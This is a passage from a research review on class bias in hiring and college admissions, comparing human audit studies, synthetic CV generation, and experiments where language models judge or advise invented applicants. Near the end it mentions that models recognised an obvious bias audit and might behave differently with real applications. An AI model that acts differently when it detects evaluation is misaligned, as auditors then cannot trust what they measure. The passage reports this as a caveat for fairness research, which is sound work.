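Unlike their employer, the employers in India apparently did not use that information accurately. Shukla found that people from disadvantaged castes were promoted more often once hired, including in the most selective jobs. If interviewers had been correctly predicting weaker performance, these employees should have done no better than their colleagues, so their higher promotion rate suggests that they had to meet a higher standard to be hired. The evidence is not conclusive, because a promotion rate is an average over everyone hired, and the test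 should compare the people from each group who only just got in. Promotions also depend partly on managers' judgement.

Caste and class overlap but are different, and caste carries a stigma that has no close British equivalent. The study is useful here because all the candidates attended the same college, so it compares graduates of the same university throughout, which the British records allow only in part. The shared college may also explain why the Indian tests showed no gap, since students at one highly selective college have probably had more similar preparation than applicants to a British accountancy firm, who come from all kinds of universities.

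Shukla's *Between College and That First Job* also uses a model of the hiring process to compare remedies. In the model, subsidies to employers who hire from disadvantaged castes are twice as cost-effective as raising students' achievement before college. Raising achievement does little because the gap does not come from differences in achievement. A quota acts like a tax on hiring and increases unemployment.

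### Elite degrees in Chile

Advantage can persist after the first job too. In *Elite Colleges and Upward Mobility to Top Jobs and Top Incomes* (2019), the economist Seth Zimmerman studied elite Chilean programmes in business-related fields. These programmes admit students strictly by score, so he could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should otherwise be alike. Admission raised the number of leadership positions people later held in large companies by 44%, and their chance of an income in the top 0.1% by 51%.

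All of the gain went to men from expensive private schools. Women and students from other schools gained nothing measurable at the top, despite having the same scores and the same degree. Zimmerman attributes much of the effect to friendships, since men from private schools who had studied together were unusually likely to lead the same company later. But Chetty and colleagues found that in America, attending an Ivy-Plus college helped rich and poor students about equally. The American result is based mostly on early jobs, so it might miss a gap that appears with promotion to the boardroom. Chile's business world may also be smaller, so that school ties count for more.

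### Discrimination or unrecorded skills

All of these studies except the one by Chetty and colleagues found that people with similar qualifications on paper fare differently depending on their background, but the gap arises at different stages of hiring. American law firms reacted to class when reading CVs, the gap in India opened at the final interview, and the gap in Britain was spread evenly across tests and interviews.

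Dilnot and colleagues interpret the British gap in two ways. In their main report, they argue that the remaining gap probably reflects different treatment by employers, because people who applied for the same jobs probably have similar motivation. In their technical appendix, they warn that the remaining gap need not be bias, because something unrecorded could affect both background and success. The appendix's interpretation is safer, because applicants to the same firm can still differ in numerical reasoning, relevant work experience or how well they speak about themselves, and none of these is in the data.

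The causes of the class gap probably differ by stage. In the online tests, most of the gap is likely to come from differences in skills or preparation, or from tests that reward things the job does not need. Different treatment is much more likely in interviews, because a person is judging the candidate and can hear their accent. The law-firm audit shows that some employers treat candidates with identical qualifications differently, and the study of Indian promotions suggests that such judgements can be wrong about who will do the job well. Neither study covers British employers, so they don't justify attributing the whole face-to-face half of the gap to discrimination.

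Some of the dispute is about what counts as a skill. A law firm might say that a partner who can talk about sailing brings in clients, and it might be right. But that ability has little to do with law, and a child can acquire it only with access to a boat. Dilnot and colleagues suggest that employers test for what a new recruit must already be able to do and teach the rest after hiring, which would remove many of these social skills from the selection process.

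Better records could reduce the uncertainty. The team asked employers for candidates' scores at each stage. With enough scores, it could check whether working-class candidates do worse at interview than other candidates with the same test results. The British records stop at the job offer, but records of performance after hiring would allow the comparison that Shukla made in India.

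## How are synthetic applicants and CVs made, and what can they show?

Few researchers get recruitment records like those the 17 British employers supplied, so many use synthetic data, which are invented records generated from a model or from statistics about real people. A researcher can make as many invented applicants as a study needs, and these applicants have no privacy to protect. But either the researcher wrote each pattern into the data or a program copied it from somewhere, which limits what the data can reveal about real applicants.

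### Why researchers invent applicants

A CV can identify its owner through names, dates and employers, so European privacy law limits who may share it. The law is stricter about sensitive details such as ethnic origin and religion. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, note that the EU's AI Act recommends using synthetic data to look for bias without processing personal data. Social class is not on the law's list of sensitive details, so privacy law is a weaker justification for the lack of data on class than on religion.

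Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their records private, and the records they do use in research tend to leave out class. Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compared its own model with general-purpose language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). The data included the gender or race candidates had declared and whether each had reached an interview or an offer, but nothing about family background.

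Fabris and colleagues surveyed 20 datasets that researchers use to study fairness in hiring. Gender was by far the most common sensitive variable, race or ethnicity appeared in six, and none listed class. Nineteen cover sourcing or screening, but none covers the later interviews conducted by people, where about half of the class gap at the British employers arose.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) made its own dataset for a recruiting example in a guide to bias in algorithms. It had found few open datasets, and some of those were of doubtful quality while others had no sensitive information.

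### Rules, statistics, fitted models and language models

The simplest method is to write the rules by hand. A researcher might give each applicant a degree result and some years of experience, both drawn at random, and add them into a score. In *Bias on demand*, Baumann et al. (2023) built a general program that generates datasets containing different forms of bias.

Researchers can make invented applicants more realistic by basing their traits on published statistics. If a census table shows that a third of adults have a degree, a third of the applicants get one. But published tables seldom combine all the variables a study needs. If 300 of 1,000 real graduates grew up poor and 300 went to an elite university, but only 30 did both, a program that draws the two traits separately will give both to about 90 of 1,000 invented graduates. The total for each trait will be right, but the link between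 class and elite education will be lost.

Fitting a model to real records can preserve such links. Iommi, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, interviewed recruitment staff at three Italian companies about how they draw up a job advertisement, and used the answers to map which decisions influence which. Their program generates each characteristic from the ones that influence it. For a numerical characteristic, the rule is

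characteristic = f(its causes) + noise

The program learns the function f from real records and takes the noise from the errors that f makes on those records. Class would fit easily into this structure, with family income as a cause of education and education as a cause of work experience. But to learn f, the program would need real records that include family income, and hardly anyone has such records.

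A language model can turn facts supplied by a researcher into a CV in natural prose, filling any gaps with whatever its training makes likely. If asked for the CV of a plumber's daughter, the model may supply a stereotype. A study of how a second model treats this applicant would then partly measure whether the two models share the stereotype.

### CVs modelled on donated ones

Saldivar and colleagues asked working people and jobseekers in Europe to donate their CVs anonymously. Between June 2023 and May 2024 they collected 1,211 CVs, mostly in Spanish, and used 948 of them. Donors also gave their age, gender and religion, and said whether they had a disability, were LGBTQ+, belonged to an ethnic minority or felt foreign in the country where they lived.

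The team removed names and contact details, translated the CVs into English and split their contents into three separate tables, which makes it harder to trace an entry back to its donor. To make a new CV, the generator takes a job sector, a number of years of experience and one personal trait, such as being a woman. It finds the real CVs that match and stops if there are fewer than about 20, to protect the donors. It works out how many entries a typical matching CV has. It picks a first degree at random, may add further degrees in a similar field, and adds jobs in chronological order up to the chosen years of experience. Finally, it adds the skills that most often accompany those degrees and jobs. The names of universities and employers come from donors with similar traits, so a finished CV mixes several people's histories.

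A research assistant read all 2,218 results and kept the 1,730 whose education, jobs and skills fitted together well. This would rule out a web-design graduate who worked as a motorcycle mechanic, or a chief executive who later became an accounting assistant. Saldivar and colleagues accept that such careers are possible. Leaving them out makes the CVs more plausible, but it may remove some of the effects of disadvantage, since people who need money quickly are more likely to take work outside their field.

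The team then showed 1,000 CVs, half of them real, to 300 online workers, who told real from invented correctly 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The distributions of age, gender and job sector, compared one variable at a time, were also similar in the two sets. These checks suggest that a single CV looks real and that the distribution of each variable is about right. They do not test the links between variables, so they would not catch the error with the 90 poor graduates from elite universities.

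This dataset has no variable for social class. The closest thing to one is the university name, which the generator moves between donors without any data on their class. The dataset also covers only six sectors, all office-based or technical, because too few people in manual trades donated CVs.

The team could easily have asked donors about their parents' jobs, but the answers would have been hard to use. Even if all 948 CVs had come from the six sectors, each combination of sector and experience band (there are four bands) would have had only about 40. Dividing those among the Social Mobility Commission's three class groups would leave about 13 each, too few for the generator to run. For the same reason, each generated CV reflects only one personal trait, so none was made to represent, for example, women from ethnic minorities. Nobody can add class later either, because the team's ethics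 protocol requires it to destroy the donated CVs once the research is published.

### Profiles written by a language model

In November 2026, researchers at Malt, a French marketplace for freelancers, published a test for software that searches for candidates (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*). They started from 660,000 real profiles, grouped the job titles into 134 occupations and found the skills typical of each. Google's Gemini model then wrote example projects for each occupation, followed by whole profiles. For each profile, the researchers gave Gemini a persona with an experience level, a tone and a preferred type of client, and sometimes told it to make typing errors.

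The result was 4,019 profiles and 400 searches. Half of the searches were detailed project descriptions and half were short queries. A smaller Gemini model rated how well every profile fitted every search, which produced about 1.6 million ratings. Three members of the team rated 80 of the same pairs. The model's rating was within one level of a person's 87% of the time, and two people's ratings were that close 86% of the time.

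The researchers then tested whether synthetic data can replace real data for training. They trained one copy of an existing search model on the synthetic profiles and another on the same amount of real data from the platform. They tested both on real searches and scored them from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the best-fitting candidates were near the top of the list.

| Extra training | Ranking score on real data | Gain |
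|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | – |
| Synthetic data | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Real data | 0.57 | 0.15 |

The synthetic data therefore gave 80% of the gain from real data. This is good evidence that invented profiles can teach a model to match skills with jobs. It gives little evidence about fairness, because the score measures agreement with what happened on the platform. If past clients avoided some kinds of freelancer for bad reasons, a model that learned to avoid them too would score higher.

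The synthetic profiles also used fewer different words than the same number of real ones, about 22,000 compared with 33,000. That loss could matter more for studying class than for matching skills, because word choice alone carried much of the information about family income in the college essays that Alvero and colleagues analysed.

To test for gender bias, Jouanneau and colleagues made 669 "twins", copies of profiles that differ only in masculine or feminine wording. In English, where little changes except a few pronouns, twins ranked less than half a place apart on average in the search results of all 11 models. In French, where job titles and adjectives also change, one popular model ranked twins an average of 525 places apart. Most of that difference was far down the list, where no recruiter would look. But when at least one twin reached that model's top ten for a project description,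 both twins did so in only 20% of cases, and the masculine version usually ranked higher. The model that was best at finding suitable candidates showed little consistent preference for either gender.

The dataset has no variable for class, and pairs of CVs that differ only in class would be harder to make than pairs that differ only in gender. French grammar determines which words change with gender, but class has no such rule, so researchers have to choose the signals, as Rivera and Tilcsik did with sailing and soccer. Even for gender, Jouanneau and colleagues warn that good results on their test are not evidence that a model is fair.

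### Bias planted on purpose

It is easier to test a method for finding bias if the tester knows how much bias there is. For a test called FairCVtest, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, invented 24,000 CVs and planted a known bias in their scores. Each CV has an education level drawn from US census figures, eight language skills, and entries for experience, availability and a letter of recommendation. It also has a photograph of a real face. A formula turns the 12 entries into a score:

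score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₂x₁₂ + noise

Each x is an entry on the CV, and each a is a weight that the team set by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. The team then made a second set of scores in which women lost points for being women. They trained neural networks to predict the scores and compared the predictions for men and women, using a measure that is zero when the two groups' predicted scores have the same distribution.

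| Scores used for training | Information besides the 12 entries | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | Gender | About 0 |
| With the penalty | Gender | 0.452 |
| With the penalty | None | About 0 |
| With the penalty | Photograph | 0.171 |

The result for photographs is a real finding. The network had no record of anyone's gender, and the program that converted the photographs into numbers was trained only to recognise faces, but the numbers still contained enough information about gender for the network to reproduce part of the penalty.

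The zero gap without gender or photographs is less informative because the team gave men and women the same mix of education, experience and languages, so nothing else on the CV indicated gender. On real CVs, much of the content is related to class, so deleting a field called "class" would not have the same effect.

FairCVtest does not mark its applicants as rich or poor. Education level is the entry most related to class, but the program draws it from the same census figures for everyone. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, later added names and real biographies from the web, but no information about family background. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) uses this version to test language models in recruitment and treats the scores without the penalty as the truth about each CV. A tool can therefore do well on the test by matching the weights that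 Peña and colleagues chose.

CDEI's recruiting example comes closer to covering class. Its 13 variables include whether the applicant attended a Russell Group university, number of A-levels, years of volunteering, gaps in the CV, writing quality and whether someone referred them for the job. Several of these are related to family background in Britain. But the income variable is the applicant's own current income, which could be low for a graduate from a rich family who is in their first job. CDEI checks for bias only by sex and race.

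### Getting back what you put in

CDEI also observes that a much higher proportion of men than women in its data got jobs. Since CDEI generated the data, that gap comes from its program and not from any employer's decisions. Reporting such a gap as an observation is harmless in a teaching example, but it would be a serious error in a study that claimed to measure discrimination.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how family income affects admission to a selective college. She invents two large groups of applicants, one better-off and one disadvantaged. In each group, SAT scores average 1100 with a standard deviation of 100. She believes that income raises scores, so she adds some points to every better-off applicant's score. The college admits everyone who scores at least 1200.

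| Points added for better-off applicants | Average gap in the data | Better-off admitted | Disadvantaged admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 30 | 30 | 24% | 16% |
| 60 | 60 | 34% | 16% |

If a researcher adds 60 points to the scores of better-off synthetic applicants, she will find that income raises scores by 60 points and that better-off applicants are about 2.2 times as likely to get in. This is the circularity problem: both results follow from the number she chose. A larger sample would make them more precise but no more likely to be true.

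Some tools make the designer's assumptions easy to see. In *FairCVtest Demo* (2020), an interactive version of FairCVtest, the user sets the amount of bias in the training data and sees how the scores change. Iommi and colleagues use a similar setting, called alpha, to control how strongly gender affects an applicant's working hours. Such assumptions are harder to notice when a program has dozens of settings, or when a language model supplied a link between income and achievement that it learned in training.

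Circularity can also make a remedy look better than it is. If the college deducts 60 points from every better-off applicant in the invented data, the two groups become identical and the remedy seems perfect. But real advantages vary. If half of better-off applicants gained 120 points from tutoring and the other half gained nothing, the average gap would still be 60 points, but the deduction would leave the tutored applicants 60 points ahead and the untutored ones 60 points behind.

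The calculation in the table is still useful if the researcher presents it as a conditional. If the score advantage is 60 points, it more than doubles the chance of admission at this cutoff, which is not obvious in advance. The researcher then needs real data to find out whether the advantage is 60 points.

### Checking fairness methods against employers' decisions

An audit study also uses invented CVs, but it avoids the circularity problem because real employers decide whom to call back. In a study of age discrimination published in 2019, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 American job openings in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security. The CVs were equally good on average at every age. Applicants aged about 50 got 18% fewer callbacks than those aged about 30, and those aged about 65 got 35% fewer. Sariola, Button and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Fairness*,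 used these data to check a common way of reducing bias in hiring software.

They trained models to copy the employers' decisions, as a firm might if it automated its screening. To measure fairness, they looked at applicants whom employers had not called back and compared the shares of younger and older ones the model would have called. Without correction, the share was about 4 percentage points higher for the younger group. They then tried the common remedy of deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. This made the share 3 points higher for older applicants, so the remedy seemed to have worked and even overcorrected slightly.

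But that check treats the employers' decisions as correct, and the audit had shown they were biased. Sariola and colleagues therefore estimated how much being younger would change each applicant's chance of a callback. Where age seemed to matter most, they changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups had equal callback rates. Measured against these changed decisions, the remedy still left a gap of 4 points against older applicants, and with a neural network the gap was nearly 10 points.

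In an example from Sariola and colleagues, correcting employers' decisions for age discrimination changes the measured gap in a model's error rates, although the model stays the same. Suppose employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the model would call back 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. If those callbacks count as mistakes, the error rates are 30% and 20%, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model would call back 15 of them. Counting these 20 as rejections raises the younger group's error rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. If 20 of the rejected older applicants should have had callbacks, and the model would call back 15 of them, then only 5 of the remaining 80, or 6.25%, count as mistakes. The gap is now about 31 points.

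The researchers repeated the test under harder conditions. In one, they doubled the discrimination in the data. In another, 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers liked. The table shows the results of the common remedy, and positive numbers mean the model favours younger applicants.

| Data and model | Gap by employers' recorded decisions | Gap by repaired decisions |
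|---|---|---|
| Original data, random forest | −3 points | +4 points |
| Discrimination doubled, random forest | −4 points | +13 points |
| Spanish more common among the young, random forest | −8 points | +15 points |
| Spanish more common among the young, neural network | −11 points | +27 points |

In each row, the usual check suggests that the model slightly favours older applicants, but the repaired data suggest that it favours younger ones. A firm that relied on its own hiring records could therefore make its software look fair while still disadvantaging the people it meant to help.

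Sariola and colleagues got a smaller gap, under 2 points, when they also trained the model on repaired decisions. That result needs more caution because they repaired the training data and the data used to judge the outcome with the same method. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good each applicant really was, and that the repair could introduce its own biases. They also tested only one dataset and one kind of discrimination.

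The warning probably applies to class, but the repair would be hard to copy. The repair works because the audit made the CVs equally good, so equal callback rates are the right target. In a firm's own records, working-class applicants differ from others in grades, universities and experience, and nobody knows what their callback rate would be without bias. Existing audits of class are also much smaller. Rivera and Tilcsik's law-firm audit produced 22 interview invitations, far too few to train a model.

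### A tool's reaction and the size of a real gap

Invented applicants are best for testing whether a tool reacts to a signal. A researcher can take Dana's CV, change only the line about mentoring first-generation students, and see whether the score changes. The result doesn't depend on whether Dana exists. Studies that ask language models to judge invented applicants, including one with 30,000 college applicants, rely on the same reasoning.

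Synthetic data can also test an audit before anyone relies on it. Suppose an employer plans to compare 100 better-off candidates with 100 working-class ones. It can invent many sets of records in which better-off candidates have a 30% chance of passing and working-class candidates have a 20% chance, then count how often the audit detects the gap. With groups this small, a standard statistical test would miss the gap more than half the time, so the employer would know to collect more data.

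Neither exercise gives the size of a real gap, because that also depends on who applies and what their CVs contain. Suppose a tool passes 30% of CVs without a certain working-class signal and 24% of otherwise identical CVs with it. If 10% of working-class applicants have the signal, it lowers their overall pass rate by 0.6 percentage points. If 80% have it, the reduction is 4.8 points. Invented CVs cannot show how common the signal is or whether the people with it would have done the job well. That takes real records, such as the applications behind the 18% like-for-like gap in Britain or the promotions that Shukla studied in India.

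## How do language models judge applicants from poorer families?

A language model that decides whom to admit may favour poorer applicants, while a similar model that gives advice may steer them towards less reputable universities. Researchers have found both patterns in experiments with invented people.

### 30,000 applicants and 60 colleges

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed experiment on admissions. The researchers built 30,000 applicants from Common App and College Board statistics. Their program placed each applicant at random in one of five equal-sized income groups, drew a household income from that group's range, and then generated the other facts, most of them from income. Income had a correlation of about 0.4 with SAT scores and about 0.15 with high school grades (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Richer applicants more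 often went to private schools and listed more activities, leadership roles and awards. Poorer applicants more often had a fee waiver or were first-generation students, with some random errors added. Half of the applicants lived in a ZIP code that matched their own income group.

Each model received nine facts about an applicant: grades, SAT score, number of activities, number of leadership roles, number of awards, first-generation status, fee waiver status, type of school and ZIP code. It had to act as an admissions committee member at one of 60 real colleges and reply "admit" or "reject". Twenty of the colleges admitted under 15% of applicants, twenty 15–30% and twenty 30–50%. Each model judged 10,000 applicants per college twice, once with a general description of the college's selectivity and once with its exact acceptance rate. The four models made 4.8 million decisions in total.

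The models were Qwen 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all small, publicly downloadable models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They did not imitate college admissions decisions well. Llama rejected almost everyone, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis. Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants even to the most selective colleges.

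### How much a fee waiver was worth

Nghiem and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. An applicant with a 20% chance of admission has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles that to 0.5, or a 33% chance. The table shows the ratios when the models had only the general description of selectivity. Each row compares applicants who are alike on the other four factors.

| Difference between applicants | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
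|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fee waiver | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| Is first-generation | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
| ZIP code one income group richer | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Public school instead of private | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Academic and activity record one fifth higher | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |

All three models strongly favoured applicants with a fee waiver or first-generation status. For Qwen, first-generation status would raise a 20% chance of admission to 72%, about as much as moving up two and a half fifths in academic record. Academic record still mattered more over its whole range, since applicants in the top fifth had 36 times the odds of admission of those in the bottom fifth.

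When the models had the exact acceptance rate, the fee-waiver ratio rose to 4.15 for Gemma and 2.42 for Mistral but fell to 1.59 for Qwen. The paper's text also mentions a fee-waiver ratio of 5.87, but that figure is not in its results table. The comparison controls for academic record only by grouping applicants into fifths. Within each fifth, poorer applicants probably had slightly weaker records, so the true preference for them may be a little larger.

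Many colleges want to give some credit for disadvantage, and most of those in the sample that publish their criteria say they consider first-generation status. But nobody chose the size of the models' preferences. A college that replaced Gemma with Qwen would make its preference for first-generation applicants several times larger without changing its policy. The models also combine an assessment of the applicant's record with a preference in a single answer, which Rambachan and colleagues warn against.

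### What changed when the models gave reasons

Nghiem and colleagues then repeated a tenth of the cases, about 240,000, and asked each model to explain its decision in up to five sentences before giving it. They state in their abstract that this strengthened the preference for disadvantaged applicants, but the regression that produces the odds ratios does not support that claim.

| Model | First-generation, decision only | First-generation, with reasons | Fee waiver, decision only | Fee waiver, with reasons |
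|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Mistral | 5.75 | 3.54 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Qwen | 10.30 | 7.22 | 1.86 | 2.10 |

When the models had to explain their decisions, the effect of first-generation status fell in all three, while the effect of a fee waiver rose in two and fell in one. The paper's interpretation of the regression, that giving reasons generally weakens the effects, is therefore too simple. Llama began admitting applicants at plausible rates once it had to explain its decisions, and it also favoured first-generation applicants and those with fee waivers.

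The claim of amplification comes from two other analyses, one of which counts reversed decisions. Models were more likely to change a rejection to an admission if the applicant was disadvantaged, and all except Gemma were also more likely to withdraw an offer if the applicant was better off.

The other analysis covers the explanations. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labelled 60,000 of them, and two of the researchers checked samples. About two-thirds mentioned first-generation status and 44% mentioned fee waivers, but only 5% mentioned the ZIP code. By these labels, the models counted first-generation status in the applicant's favour in 84% of the explanations about first-generation applicants. More surprisingly, they counted the lack of it against the applicant in 46% of the explanations about other applicants. In one example, Llama rejected a private-school applicant to Amherst College partly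 because the applicant's background might indicate "a level of privilege that is not aligned with Amherst's values".

A model's reversals can favour poorer applicants even as the odds ratio falls. Suppose a model first admits 40 of 100 first-generation applicants and 10 of 100 others, an odds ratio of 6. When it has to give reasons, it reverses 20 of the 60 rejections in the first group and 18 of the 90 in the second. It also withdraws 4 of the 40 offers in the first group and 2 of the 10 in the second. First-generation applicants therefore have a larger share of their rejections reversed and a smaller share of their offers withdrawn. But the model now admits 56 of them and 26 of the others, which lowers the odds ratio to 3.6.

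Nghiem and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so the regression is better evidence than the models' explanations of how much disadvantage affected decisions.

### Advice for "low-class" students

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice that language models give applicants, rather than the admissions decisions they make. The researchers invented 360 students, one for each combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three financial backgrounds ("high-class", "moderate-class" and "low-class"). Each student asked for three universities with master's programmes that offered a good chance of acceptance. The researchers put each request to three small models ten times and scored the recommended universities by world ranking, from 1 for the top university to 0 for any outside the top 1,200.

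| Model | "High-class" | "Moderate-class" | "Low-class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Mistral's score fell by 41% from the highest class to the lowest, which is like dropping from about 44th in the world to about 513th. Llama's fell by 12% and Gemma's by 16%.

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping" because many top universities offer scholarships that the models effectively ignored. The worry is fair, but the students had mentioned money, and a cheaper university can be good advice for someone who has little. The study has no data on fees or scholarships and measures a university's accessibility by the distance between capital cities, so it can't distinguish sensible advice from low expectations. The basic question also didn't include grades.

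Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) found that class labels affected language models' judgments of students much less when the models also had information about grades and attendance. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, they had newer models act as a school counsellor and answer questions on a four-point scale. When a description gave little more than a label, a "low-income" student scored 0.59 points lower on plans after graduation than "a student" with no label, and an "affluent" one scored 0.39 higher. Across all the class labels, the average gap was 0.31 points with minimal information and 0.08 when the description gave average grades and attendance. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest class gaps, and GPT-5.2 had almost none.

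Even so, a student who asks a chatbot for ideas may well not mention grades at first, and bad advice then can cancel out an admissions preference. Suppose a college's model raises the admission rate of poor applicants from 20% to 30%, but chatbot advice leads 40 of every 100 would-be applicants from poor families not to apply. The college then admits 18 of those 100 instead of 20.

### Hobbies and languages on anonymous CVs

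Employers often remove names from CVs to prevent bias, but other details can still suggest an applicant's ethnicity or sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote one CV for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each CV. The versions differed only in a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one sex. For example, a Chinese man might volunteer at a repair workshop, and a Malay candidate at a mosque.

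The 18 models in the study could identify each candidate's ethnic group and sex almost perfectly. They also treated the versions differently, whether they compared two CVs or scored each one alone. On average, CVs that suggested Chinese men ranked highest, and those that suggested Malay or Indian candidates ranked lowest. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably narrow the gap, which grew slightly on average.

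The study's comparisons between marked and unmarked CVs need more caution. Only the marked CVs had the extra section, so a model might simply prefer the fuller document. *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of anonymised CVs, treats this design as a possible source of artificial preferences. The differences between ethnic groups are more reliable, because all of their CVs had the extra section.

The markers in Tan and colleagues' study signal ethnicity and sex more than class. They mention that hobbies can also reveal socioeconomic background, but they made no working-class or upper-class versions. The study is still relevant because deleting names does not remove details like the sailing and polo that helped male applicants to American law firms.

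### Why the direction differs

The results probably differ because some signals, such as a fee waiver, show hardship directly, while others only suggest it. Developers train models to avoid discriminating against disadvantaged groups, and a model may compensate for a disadvantage when it is obvious. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found something similar for race and sex, with some models favouring Black and female candidates over equally qualified others for software jobs.

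A model may treat an indirect sign of wealth, such as a private school or a wealthy ZIP code, as a sign of quality. In the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, the models favoured applicants with a fee waiver, an explicit sign of hardship, but they also slightly favoured those from richer ZIP codes and private schools. Models may also treat the name of a university as a sign of quality. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hiring models still preferred prestigious education after training had reduced their bias by race and sex.

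In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between people described only by class, for example to say which of two should get a job. Some models, especially Anthropic's, usually refused. But questions that hinted at class through an occupation or a neighbourhood got biased answers instead of refusals. The researchers work for a company that sells AI security, which has an interest in finding such gaps.

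The wording of the signal cannot be the whole explanation, because "low-class" and "low-income" are also explicit, and those labels lowered the results in the two advice studies. The models in those studies had a different task. Suggesting where a student might get in, or what she might do after school, is a forecast, and poorer students do on average end up at less prestigious universities. When a model decides whom to admit, it can treat need as a reason to admit an applicant.

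*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models on ten Chilean surnames that suggest elite families and ten common ones. The models first guessed the university prestige and type of school associated with each name by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. Seven gave the elite names clearly more points for high status, with a gap of 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored invented candidates for college places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. For five models, the effect of the surname was too small to matter in practice. Results for the other three were less precise and showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The models associated names with class, but this hardly affected their scores when they had other evidence about the candidate.

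Models do not always favour the needier person when they hand something out, however. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large models chose the person from the Global South 75–87% of the time, mainly when that person's country was poor. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, did so 15% and 30% of the time. The models that favoured poor applicants in the admissions audit were about as small, so size alone does not predict whom a model favours. The study also concerns countries, not families. No experiment here varies both the kind of class signal and the kind of task for the same applicant, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

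### Audits of newer models

Several audits from 2026 measure class in newer models, but none repeats the admissions test with fee waivers and first-generation status. The surname study comes closest, since it includes college places and models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. But a surname is only one weak sign of class among the many in a real application. In the counselling study, a "first-generation" label slightly raised ratings overall, but the study lists it under immigrant background, so the label may not refer to parents' education.

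The 2024 results may no longer hold. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in CV screening reversed direction from one generation of models to another. Bias also varies among models of similar age. Kumar and colleagues found biased answers in 0.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34% for one of Mistral's small models. Questions about education produced less bias (2%) than questions about lifestyle (25%), which is mildly reassuring for admissions.

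The design of an audit can also create or hide an effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical care, changing only the applicant's name. They found no reliable demographic effect in any of their 36 planned comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models also recognised an obvious audit nearly every time, so they may behave differently when they read real applications.

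## What can policymakers take from these studies?

A hypothetical university scores every applicant by formula and plans to add 30 points for anyone whose family income is below the median. Its governors want to know how many more poor students will come, how well those students will do and whether their degrees will lead to good jobs. They also have to decide what they mean by fair, because equal treatment in admissions can conflict with equal treatment in hiring. The five kinds of study below could help them answer these questions.

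| Kind of study | What it can show about the bonus | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Which results follow from stated conditions, for example that some quota would select the same people | Colleges, applicants and employers behave roughly as the model describes |
| Simulation on past applicants | How many more poor applicants would have had offers last year, and the likely effect on grades | The same people apply, and students admitted with lower scores do as well as those scores predict |
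| Linked records | What became of similar students who narrowly got in or narrowly missed out | The two groups were alike, and the students the bonus admits will resemble them |
| Audit study | Whether a reader or employer treats the same person differently when one class signal changes | The signal is realistic, and evaluators act as they would with real applications |
| Synthetic data | Whether the admissions software applies the bonus as intended | The invented applicants resemble real ones in the ways that matter for the test |

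Some theorems apply without any facts about the university, such as the equivalence of bonuses and quotas, which holds there as it does in Chile. Others depend on details that the governors would have to check. In the model by Kannan and colleagues, for example, employers can offset a college's preference only if they know each graduate's group, so the governors should find out what local recruiters can see on an application form.

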